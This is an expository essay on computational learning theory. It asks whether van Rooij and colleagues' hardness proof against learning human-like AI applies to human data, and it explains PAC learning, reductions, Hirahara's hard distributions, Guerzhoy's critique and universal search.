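# Do proofs that learning is hard apply to human data? The requirement to succeed on every distribution

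## What does it mean to prove that something is hard to learn?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a machine can work out from examples, and how much data and computing time it needs. Some of its results are algorithms with proofs that they work. Others are hardness proofs, which show that no fast algorithm can do a certain learning task, usually on the assumption that some other well-studied problem has no fast algorithm either. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a hardness proof, the Ingenia theorem, from which they concluded that nobody can feasibly obtain human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Critics led by Michael Guerzhoy answered that the proof concerns learners that must cope with every possible source of data, and that human behaviour is a single, highly structured source. Most of the vocabulary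 needed to follow this exchange dates from 1984.

### The learning model

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) proposed treating learning as a kind of computation. Under this definition, a machine has learned a task if it ends up with a program for it that nobody explicitly wrote into it. Valiant's model is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

The model starts from a data distribution, written $D$, which is a probability law that produces pairs of an input and its correct output. It combines an input distribution, which fixes how often each input occurs, with a target, which is the rule that gives the correct output for each input. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, uses the example of telling lions from other animals by yes-or-no attributes such as "is large", "has claws" and "lives in a circus". The target is the rule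 that separates lions from the rest, and the input distribution reflects how common each sort of animal is. The input distribution affects how well a rule works. If all the animals come from circuses, "has claws" may be enough to pick out the lions, though it would be a poor rule in the wild.

A learner is an algorithm that receives samples from $D$ and returns a program to predict the outputs for new inputs. Its success depends only on how well the program predicts new samples from the same $D$, and two kinds of failure are allowed. The program may be wrong on a small share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. When the task is to recognize lions, for example, it may misjudge undersized lions because the sample included none. The program may also be badly wrong with a small probability $\delta$, because every lion in the sample may happen to have been a circus lion that walks on two legs.

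A class of targets is PAC-learnable if a single learner, given enough samples, returns a program with error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, every target in the class and every input distribution. Efficient learning also limits the running time. Valiant's learner saw only positive examples and could also query an oracle, but his definition already required success on every distribution, and the definition in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) still does. Theorists call a claim distribution-free if it includes this requirement, and distribution-specific if it concerns learning under an input distribution that is fixed or restricted in advance.

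### Parity, and the two costs of learning

A parity is a rule with a secret subset of the input bits. It outputs 1 if that subset contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the input has three bits and the secret subset is the first and third, then 110 gives 1, because only the first of the two secret bits is a one, and 111 gives 0, because both are. With 20 input bits, each bit is either in the subset or out, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible subsets.

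If all inputs are equally likely and every label is correct, 30 samples are almost always enough to identify the right subset. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, as *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) points out, so each sample has an even chance of ruling out any given wrong subset. The probability that a given wrong subset fits all 30 samples is therefore $2^{-30}$, and the chance that any of the million-odd wrong subsets does is below one in a thousand.

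A similar count works for other input distributions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives it in the form

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules and $m$ is a sufficient number of samples. The proof takes three steps. A rule with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random sample with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. It agrees with $m$ independent samples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Multiplying by $|H|$ bounds the chance that any bad rule at all survives, and the formula follows. For parity on 20 bits, with 1% error and 99% confidence, it gives 1,847 samples whatever the input distribution. These samples may fail to identify the subset. If the seventh bit is always 0, no sample can reveal whether it belongs, but then it makes no difference to new inputs either.

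Since $m$ grows only with the logarithm of $|H|$, a class of $2^n$ rules needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $n$. But a rich enough class can require more samples than a learner can get. If the target could be any rule on 20 bits, for example, seeing the outputs for half of the inputs reveals nothing about the other half. Aaronson notes that for some infinite classes, one can construct a distribution from which no finite number of samples suffices.

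Learning also takes computation. The formula guarantees that a rule which fits the samples will probably predict well, but it gives no method for finding such a rule. With 20 bits, a computer can try all the subsets. With 300 bits, it can't, because there are about $2\times10^{90}$ of them, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, is a shortcut for learning parity. Klivans and Servedio's *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes it as the standard algorithm. Write $s_i = 1$ if bit $i$ is in the secret subset and $s_i = 0$ if it is not. Each sample is then a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In the three-bit example, the sample 110 with output 1 gives $s_1+s_2=1$, and the sample 111 with output 0 gives $s_1+s_2+s_3=0$. Subtracting one equation from the other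 leaves $s_3=1$. A third sample, 011 with output 1, gives $s_2+s_3=1$, so $s_2=0$ and $s_1=1$. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits, so 300 bits take about 27 million steps. The method depends on correct labels, and *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) describes how much harder the problem becomes when some labels are wrong.

For other classes, the samples are sufficient but no efficient way to learn from them is known. One example from cryptography is a family of pseudorandom functions. Anyone who holds a function's secret seed can compute the function quickly, but without the seed no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from coin flips. An $n$-bit seed allows at most $2^n$ functions, so a number of samples proportional to $n$ is enough in principle. But an efficient learner that could predict the next output could also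 distinguish the function from coin flips, which by assumption no efficient algorithm can do. Valiant made essentially this argument about encryption schemes in 1984. The dispute between van Rooij's group and its critics is also about computational hardness.

### Reductions, and what they rest on

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. On a 100-bit input, a cubic algorithm takes a million steps, while one whose steps double with each extra bit takes about $10^{30}$.

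Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

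Researchers prove this with a reduction, which is a quick translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. If the new problem were easy, the old one would be easy too. Leonard Pitt and Valiant found a short reduction of this kind for learning.

The known hard problem is to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The learning problem is to learn a rule made of three lists of input bits, which outputs "yes" if all the bits on at least one list are ones. To turn the map into training examples, we assign one bit to each country. For each country, we add an example labelled "yes", with a zero at that country's bit and ones everywhere else. For each pair of neighbours, we add an example labelled "no", with zeros at both countries' bits and ones everywhere else.

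If the map has a valid colouring, each colour gives a list of the countries that do *not* have it. A red country's example passes the red list because its only zero is at that country, which the list omits. The example for a pair of neighbours fails every list because the two have different colours, so each list includes at least one of them. The three lists therefore fit the whole table. Conversely, any three lists that fit the table give a valid colouring that colours each country by a list its example passes. If two neighbours had the same list, it would omit both, so their joint example would come out "yes" although its label is "no".

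If $D$ picks rows of this table at random, and the allowed error is smaller than the probability of drawing any one row, a successful learner must fit every row and so colour the map. An efficient learner that succeeded on every distribution would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. The mathematician constructs the distribution in this argument from the map rather than observing it.

The proof assumes that the learner must answer in the form of three lists. Every such rule can be rewritten as an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of at most three bits, and Valiant had already shown that rules in this form are efficiently learnable. The proof therefore does not apply to a learner that can return any program. Aaronson reported in 2011 that theorists knew how to prove hardness for such learners only from cryptographic assumptions.

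All of these results are conditional. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, and Kearns and colleagues observe that if the two were equal, every reasonable class of concepts would be learnable. Their hardness results use a slightly stronger assumption, RP ≠ NP, because learners may use randomness. Fortnow firmly believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

Other assumptions may be less secure. One of them is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be true. OpenAI said on 26 October 2026 that a model it had built had disproved this conjecture. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, does not judge the proof but calculates that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every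 input a computer could store. A refutation of this kind would remove the premise of many hardness results, but it would not refute P ≠ NP or help anyone solve formulas in practice.

### Worst case and average case

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those instances may be common or rare. Average-case hardness is stronger and is defined relative to a specific distribution. It means that every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the instances drawn from that distribution.

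Parity shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Suppose a learner considers only subsets of at most three bits, which leaves 1,351 candidates when there are 20 input bits. It fails the worst-case standard because the secret subset may have ten bits. It also fails on average if the subset is chosen uniformly at random, because more than 99.8% of subsets have more than three bits. But it is a good learner if the subsets that actually come up never have more than three bits.

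*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness as a major open question. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average under a samplable distribution, meaning one from which an efficient program can draw examples. The restriction to samplable distributions matters because without it, the difference between worst case and average case disappears. Leonid Levin proved that there is a contrived distribution under which any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan say, however, that one can argue that any distribution occurring in nature should be samplable.

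PAC learning combines both standards. It averages over inputs, since the learner may get a few wrong, and it takes the worst case over targets and input distributions.

The reason for that last demand is fairly practical. Earlier statistical methods could find approximate rules by assuming a particular input distribution, and Kearns and colleagues object that such assumptions need not match nature. Their remedy is to assume only that some fixed distribution exists, which may be anything and which the learner need not know. A guarantee of this kind requires no knowledge of which inputs the world will supply. The parity learner has it: 1,847 clean samples are enough however lopsided the inputs are, provided that the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. (That proviso is a real one, and Aaronson considers it the most serious drawback of the basic model.)

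A distribution-free hardness proof rules out this guarantee. It shows that for every efficient learner, there is at least one combination of a target and an input distribution on which it falls short. That combination may be as artificial as the table made from the map.

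## Where does the proof about human-like AI quantify over every distribution?

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The Ingenia theorem is named after a thought experiment in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). An engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning, under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw error-free, unbiased samples of situations paired with what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Human cognition is assumed to be a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a human must exist. The question is whether Dr. Ingenia can find such a program, or a rough approximation to one, in a realistic amount of time.

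This task is called AI-by-Learning. Informally, the learner can sample from a distribution $D$ of human behaviour and must find a program that behaves approximately like $D$.

In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits and a behaviour is a string of $m$ bits. Out of the set $B$ of all possible behaviours, a subset $B_s$ counts as human-like in situation $s$, so a program that picks at random succeeds with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. The learner also receives a number $K$, the maximum length of the program it may return, which represents the memory Dr. Ingenia has available. It has to find a program $A$ of length at most $K$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$ over the sampling, satisfies

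$$\Pr_{s\sim D_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]-\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}\ \ge\ \epsilon(n).$$

In this definition, $\delta(n)$ is the probability that learning succeeds, whereas in PAC learning $\delta$ is the probability that it fails. Both $\delta(n)$ and $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny as long as they are non-negligible, meaning they shrink no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Suppose that $n$ is 1,000, both functions are $1/n^2$, and each situation has two possible behaviours, one of them human-like. Dr. Ingenia then needs a program that is right 50.0001% of the time, and the method has to produce such a program in only one attempt out of a million.

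The requirement is deliberately weak, because that makes a proof that nobody can meet it more impressive. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades can at best be a "decoy" of human cognition and will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

The informal version introduces $D$ as the behaviour that humans may display. The formal version requires only that $D$ produce pairs of bit strings and that each situation have a fixed number of acceptable behaviours. Any distribution that meets these two conditions qualifies, even if it has nothing to do with people.

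### What the reduction feeds to the learner

The proof is a reduction, like the one from map colouring to learning lists. Its starting point is a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. An instance consists of a way to sample from a distribution over $n$-bit inputs with one-bit labels, a size limit $k$, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts the label perfectly.
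- No program of size at most $k$, however slow, predicts the label with probability above $1/2+1/2^{n^c}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. If $c$ is one half and $n$ is 10,000, then in the second case every short program has an advantage of at most $2^{-100}$ over a coin flip.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this "a somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. That alone is not an objection, since reductions often start from unrelated problems, such as map colouring in proofs about learning.

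Now suppose that somebody has an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning. The reduction uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, with its distribution $D$.
2. Call its inputs "situations" and its labels "behaviours", set $K=k$, and run the learner on samples from $D$.
3. Test the program that the learner returns on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program. If it clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

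The learner must at least occasionally return a program that beats chance if a perfect short program exists, and it cannot return one if no short program beats chance. Running the learner repeatedly and testing the programs it returns can therefore distinguish the two cases. If the learner succeeds in one run out of a hundred, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%, and a few hundred thousand fresh samples are enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50%. The numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially, so an efficient learner would give an efficient algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. No such algorithm exists unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

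The requirement to succeed on every distribution enters at step 2. The learner was supposed to be a method for learning human behaviour, but here it runs on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, and the proof relies on it to succeed there too. That is legitimate only if the definition of AI-by-Learning requires success on all these distributions. The appendix to the proof does define it this way: the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes its requirement that the learner succeed "regardless of the distribution". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

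If $L$ stands for any efficient learner, the proof establishes that

$$\forall L\ \ \exists D:\ L\text{ fails on }D,$$

while the conclusion about human-like AI needs

$$\forall L:\ L\text{ fails on }D_{\text{human}}.$$

In the first statement, a different distribution may defeat each learner, and $D_{\text{human}}$ need not be among them.

### How Hirahara builds the hard distributions

The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a question that had been open for about thirty years. The hard distributions are essentially encrypted messages. A simplified version of the construction starts from a list of committees with overlapping membership. Finding the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of every committee is NP-hard.

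We give each person a key, a long random string that never changes. To generate a training example, we flip a coin to choose the label. We then split the label into one random bit per committee, so that the bits add up to the label modulo 2, and give each committee's bit to all its members. We encrypt each member's copy by using the member's key to pick a subset of some fresh random bits and adding the parity of that subset to the copy. The input is all the encrypted copies and the fresh random bits, and the correct output is the label.

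For example, suppose Ana and Ben form one committee, Ben and Cleo form another, and the label is 1. The label might be split into a 0 for the first committee and a 1 for the second. A program that stores Ben's key can decrypt both bits and add them to get the label, and it can predict every other label from this source in the same way. A program that stores only Ana's key can recover the 0, but that doesn't help it predict the label, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

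Random keys cannot be compressed, so a short program has room for only a few of them. If a small group covers all the committees, a short program containing that group's keys is always right. If every group that covers them is large, no short program beats chance, even with unlimited running time. So anyone who could tell these cases apart could tell whether a small group exists. Hirahara starts from a more elaborate selection problem, and the main technical contribution is proving that no small program can contain the information in many random functions.

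It is hard to think of a human activity like this. The inputs look like pure noise, and the correct response depends on keys that never appear in them. A program that lacks the key for even one committee does no better than a coin flip, whereas in most human activities partial knowledge helps. For example, someone who knows only how the chess pieces move can rule out most conceivable moves, and so predict a player's next move better than chance.

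These labels are easy to predict if the program can be a little longer. Each label is a sum of encrypted bits and parities, so it is a parity of some of the input bits. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the samples. It is NP-hard to decide whether that rule can be compressed into a program below the size limit.

A parity on $n$ bits takes $n$ bits to write down, one for each input bit, so a program with room for slightly more than $n$ bits can always hold the rule that Gaussian elimination finds. The size limit in the instances that Hirahara proved hard must therefore be below roughly the length of a single input. The same is true of the AI-by-Learning instances that the reduction produces, because it sets $K=k$. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and so work with a larger $K$. On these distributions, enough memory to store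 slightly more than one situation would make the problem easy. This seems to be a second way in which the hard cases differ from an AI company's task, though Guerzhoy does not make this point.

The size limit would be difficult to remove from the proof. In 2022 Hirahara called it an outstanding open question whether PAC learning from correctly labelled samples can be proved NP-hard even when the learner may return a program of any reasonable length. If such a proof worked for distributions that small circuits can sample, it would show that worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness, which is the open question that Bogdanov and Trevisan describe. Cryptography provides distributions that are hard to learn even without a tight size limit, such as those from pseudorandom functions, but this requires stronger assumptions than the hardness of NP. It also gives no more reason than the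 proof does to think that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy objects that $D$ stands for two different things in the argument. The objection has circulated since 2024. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists it as a 2026 publication in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the Ingenia theorem.

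Suppose first that $D$ is the distribution of human behaviour. The name AI-by-Learning then fits the problem, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to this problem. A learner might do well on human data and still fail on the encrypted committees, in which case step 2 of the reduction does not work.

If $D$ can instead be any samplable distribution, the reduction works, but AI-by-Learning is then just the general problem of learning from examples. Its intractability means that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn, and Guerzhoy points out that this has been well known since Valiant's 1984 paper.

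The mathematics is slightly stronger than this second part suggests. Valiant's argument needed a cryptographic assumption, while Hirahara's needs only the hardness of NP, though it requires the size limit. This improvement advances learning theory but adds no information about people.

Guerzhoy also calls the reduction "incorrect", but accepts in the same discussion that the proof can work under the appendix's definition, so "incorrect" seems too strong. I see no reason to reject the theorem under that definition.

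The theorem does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable. Guerzhoy compares inferring that claim from the theorem to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because SAT, the general problem of solving such formulas, is NP-complete. The formula might have only two terms in each clause, and a fast algorithm can solve formulas of that kind.

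One possible answer is that the proof only covers distributions $D$ that are samplable, and human behaviour is plausibly samplable too if cognition is computation. Guerzhoy reads van Rooij's group as attaching some importance to this restriction, and replies that it excludes far too little. A samplable distribution can consist of strings that no person would ever produce, or of the outputs of a cryptographic hash function. Human behaviour is much more constrained. A record of human chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. Human behaviour and the encrypted committees can therefore both be samplable without being equally hard to learn.

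The dilemma also affects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and need a much better result, so the real task must be at least as hard as the formal problem. Better data and a lower target make the formal problem easier, but it is also harder in one respect, because it requires success on every samplable distribution while an engineer needs success on only one. As Guerzhoy points out, a problem that is easier in some ways and possibly harder in others does not give a lower bound.

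For the same reason, the theorem does not support the prediction that AI systems will be wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations. A system's failure on encrypted committees would not show how often it differs from what people do. Rigorous comparisons between AI systems and people may still show large differences, but those would be empirical findings.

Guerzhoy does not claim to show that human-like AI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij's group that nobody has proved it is inevitable. Guerzhoy also discusses what a repaired proof would need, including a precise definition of "human-like", an account of inductive bias, and an answer to whether people who carry out algorithms produce unlearnable data. As of October 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply.

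### Would the same proof rule out image recognition?

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton successfully trained a neural network to classify these photographs. But if we replace "situations" with photographs and "behaviours" with their labels, every step of the proof stays the same, because no step uses a fact about human behaviour. The proof would then seem to show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable.

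Substituting ImageNet stays quite close to the original subject, though a defender might object that it is too narrow. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish systems for a single domain, such as chess programs, from human cognition, which can deal with arbitrary new problems, but their proof does not assume this generality. The formal problem requires only that the programming language can express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines, and such a language can also express image classifiers. The paper also extends its conclusion from cognition as a whole to single capacities, including perception. People also supplied the ImageNet labels, so labelling a photograph is itself something that humans do in a situation.

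An intractable problem can still be solvable at the sizes that come up in practice, and ImageNet has a fixed size. Guerzhoy acknowledges the remote possibility that ImageNet is such a case, and so gives a second example, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This rule makes sense for images of any size. A learner can compute the average for each sample and look for the threshold that separates the two labels, in time that grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. With the same substitution, the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, which is plainly false. This example is more convincing than ImageNet because it does not depend on how well any particular network performs.

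Van Rooij and colleagues could also answer that image classifiers do not see as humans do, and they cite studies in which neural networks differ from human vision and speech recognition when tested more closely. But to meet the theorem's standard, a classifier only has to beat chance by a non-negligible margin. The standard ImageNet competition has 1,000 categories, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time, and the 2012 network did far better.

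The substitution fairly tests whether the proof supports a conclusion about a particular source of data, but it does not refute the theorem. If "ImageNet-by-Learning" meant learning from every samplable distribution, it would also be intractable, however easy the actual photographs were to learn.

The size limit in the hard cases is also far from practice. The 2012 network took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input, or about 1.2 million bits each. It had tens of millions of parameters, so its program was many times longer than its input. A program that long relative to its input could store the parity rule that Gaussian elimination finds for Hirahara's distributions.

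## Why is a single fixed distribution trivial to learn?

Taken literally, Guerzhoy's objection that human behaviour is only one distribution proves too much, because an efficient learner exists for almost any single distribution, for a reason unrelated to learning.

### One learner for all, or one for each

Imagine a machine with one button and one lamp. On some machines the lamp always lights up red when someone presses the button, and on others it always lights up green. There is a single input, the press, and there are two possible labels, so there are only two distributions to learn. Here is how three learners do on them:

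| Learner | Red machine | Green machine |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "red" without any samples | always right | always wrong |
| Predicts "green" without any samples | always wrong | always right |
| Takes one sample and copies its label | always right | always right |

Without samples, each machine has a learner that is right about it, the first learner for red machines and the second for green ones, but no single learner is right about every machine. With one sample, the third learner is right about every machine because it can copy the label.

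In symbols, the two claims are

$$\forall D\ \exists L:\ L\text{ succeeds on }D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists L\ \forall D:\ L\text{ succeeds on }D.$$

For each distribution $D$ that some short program predicts well, there is a learner that succeeds on $D$, if the choice of learner may depend on $D$. By the Ingenia theorem, no single efficient learner succeeds on all of these distributions.

### The learner that ignores its data

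The standard definitions allow the first two learners in the table, even though they look like cheats. A learner is any procedure that turns samples into a program, so a procedure that returns the same program every time qualifies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) count such a constant rule as a learning algorithm in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*.

Take any distribution $D$ for which a good program $A$ exists. We can write a learner that contains the text of $A$ and prints it. This learner needs no samples, takes about as many steps as $A$ has characters, and never fails.

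For human behaviour, van Rooij and colleagues themselves assume that the program $A$ exists. It is "the algorithm that generates" $D$, and one of the favourable conditions they grant Dr. Ingenia is a guarantee that some algorithm meets the low standard of AI-by-Learning. A learner that prints this algorithm solves the problem for human behaviour. Their conclusion needs every efficient learner to fail on $D_{\text{human}}$, but their own assumptions imply that this one succeeds.

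This doesn't help the critics much, because to write such a learner, somebody must already have the program Dr. Ingenia is looking for. The same trick works on any single question. One of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" correctly answers whether P equals NP, but that doesn't make the question easy. Complexity theory measures how the work grows over an infinite family of questions, so it assigns no difficulty to a single question.

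Valiant's informal idea of learning ruled out storing the answer in advance, since it required that nobody had explicitly written the program into the machine. The formal definition has no such requirement, but it has a similar effect because the learner must succeed on many distributions, and no single stored answer is right for all of them.

### When the inputs grow

Storing the answer is harder if the inputs keep getting longer. Van Rooij and colleagues let the length $n$ of a situation increase, so their $D$ is a sequence of distributions, one for each $n$. A learner is a finite text that has to handle the whole sequence.

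Suppose that for every $n$, coin flips choose the subset of $n$ bits that defines a secret parity. A learner could store the 20-bit answer for $n=20$ or the 300-bit answer for $n=300$. No finite text can contain the answers for all $n$, because independent coin flips have no short common description. A parity learner doesn't need to store them, since Gaussian elimination finds each subset from the samples.

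Suppose a fresh random seed is drawn for each $n$, and the $n$-bit inputs are labeled by the pseudorandom function with that seed. If pseudorandom functions exist, then with probability 1 every efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing on this one sequence of distributions at only finitely many sizes. For any particular learner, the chance of doing so on a random $n$-bit seed eventually falls below $1/n^2$. These chances have a finite sum over all sizes, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the learner succeeds only finitely often, with probability 1. Since there are only countably many learners, with probability 1 this holds for all of them at once.

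A single source can therefore be hard to learn if it goes on for ever and its rules at different sizes are unrelated. Under van Rooij and colleagues' assumptions, human behaviour is not such a source. They take $D$ to come from the cognition of one person or a finite collection of people, so one finite algorithm generates the behaviour at every size, and a learner needs to store it only once. They also hold that people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts and, with pen and paper, compute anything computable. This makes the set of situations unbounded but leaves the algorithm finite. A defender of the theorem could drop the assumption that one finite algorithm generates all the behaviour and let the required program grow with $n$, but would then need a reason to think that its parts are as unrelated as random seeds.

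### Searching through every learner

A learner can match the one with the stored answer without knowing the answer. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way of searching through all programs, and Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, applies it to learning. The user first chooses a time limit, such as $n^2$ steps, where $n$ now stands for the number of samples. The algorithm then works as follows:

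1. List the first $\log n$ programs in a fixed order that eventually includes every possible learner.
2. Run each of them on 99% of the samples, and stop it if it reaches the time limit.
3. Test the predictors they return on the other 1%.
4. Return the predictor with the fewest errors.

Suppose that some learner within the time limit has expected error $G(n)$ on $D$. Nakkiran proves that the error $G^*(n)$ of the search satisfies

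$$G^*(n)\ \le\ G(0.99n)+15\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n}{n}}\qquad\text{for large enough } n,$$

and that its running time is only slightly more than $n^2$. The last term is the cost of choosing between predictors on the basis of a limited test. The search itself doesn't depend on $D$. If any efficient learner would succeed on human behaviour, including one that nobody has thought of, then we can already write down a learner that would eventually do about as well. Nakkiran's examples of learners it would eventually match include GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with its exact weights and further training on the samples.

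A "large enough" sample can be impractically large, because the algorithm tries the $k$-th program on the list only when $n$ exceeds $e^k$. With a million samples, it tries 13 programs. A learner whose code is only 20 bits long comes after about a million others, so the search needs more than $10^{455{,}000}$ samples to reach it.

Levin's own method, as *The New AI* describes it, instead gives each program a fixed fraction of the total running time. If that fraction halves with each additional bit of code, a program of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) runs $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, times slower than it would alone. This factor stays the same however much data there is, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant and ignore it.

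Prior knowledge can reduce the constant. According to a theorem in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), compressing a solution by $\Delta$ more bits makes the search for it $2^\Delta$ times faster. If engineers knew enough about human behaviour to shorten the description of a good learner from 1,000 bits to 900, they would speed up the search by a factor of about $10^{30}$, but the constant would still be about $10^{271}$.

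In practice, Dr. Ingenia needs to find a learner with a small constant. For a single distribution, a proof that an efficient learner exists gives no information about that constant. Nakkiran makes a similar point about the whole field, arguing that the best asymptotic rates are easy to get, so researchers need another measure of progress in learning algorithms.

### No free lunch

Nakkiran's algorithm seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results showing, roughly, that no learner is best everywhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a version from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. If there are at least $2n$ possible inputs, then for every learner there is a distribution on which some rule is always right but the learner's expected error after $n$ samples is at least 1/4.

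The proof uses $2n$ equally likely inputs, each labelled by a coin flip. The $n$ samples leave at least half of the inputs unseen, and on those any learner is wrong half the time on average. Its error averaged over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so its error is at least 1/4 on some labelling. The theorem compares this learner with one that is hard-coded to output that labelling and so makes no errors.

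The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict the guarantee for universal search, and Nakkiran again explains why by the order of quantifiers. In the theorem, the bad distribution is chosen after $n$ is fixed, so it can depend on $n$. Nakkiran's guarantee is for a fixed distribution as $n$ grows. It also compares the search only with computable learners.

The theorem doesn't do the work of the Ingenia theorem either, because the learner in this proof lacks samples rather than computing time.

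David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer's original results were about averages. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's example, someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are 8 possible sequences and 128 ways of predicting. Each method makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on three sequences, and three mistakes on one sequence. All 128 methods, including the one that always predicts "tasty", therefore have an average error of 1/2.

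Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving every sequence the same weight amounts to assuming that past observations carry no information about future ones, which would make learning impossible. They see no reason to accept this assumption, but they do accept the weaker conclusion that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

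Every such algorithm must therefore have an inductive bias, meaning it prefers some rules to others that fit the same data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by all possible targets. Roughly, one vector records how strongly the learner favours each target and the other how probable each target is, so a learner does well if it favours the probable targets.

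Guerzhoy uses this idea against attempts to repair the Ingenia proof. A real learner has a particular bias, which may suit human data even if a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image and is easy to train on natural images. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever discover a good bias for human-like AI, but points out that nobody has proved this. The argument doesn't refute the theorem as it stands, since every bias is wrong for some distribution, but it does matter when the claim is about human data.

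Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a model, which is a set of rules the user considers worth trying. Learning theory can then guarantee good performance relative to that model. The assumption behind the guarantee may concern only chess moves or photographs, for example, and need not hold for the world in general.

This argument draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused David Hume of swapping quantifiers. Hume held that all reasoning from past to future relies on one assumption, that nature is uniform. Sober replied that each piece of such reasoning relies on some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. Likewise, an engineer who wants to learn human behaviour needs an assumption about human behaviour, and whether the data satisfy it is an empirical question.

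### Between all distributions and one

Learning theorists have found ways to relax the requirement to succeed on every distribution without making learning trivial. In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions*, Benedek and Itai (1991) fix the input distribution in advance but leave the target unknown. The same learner must succeed for every target in the class, so it can't just output a stored answer.

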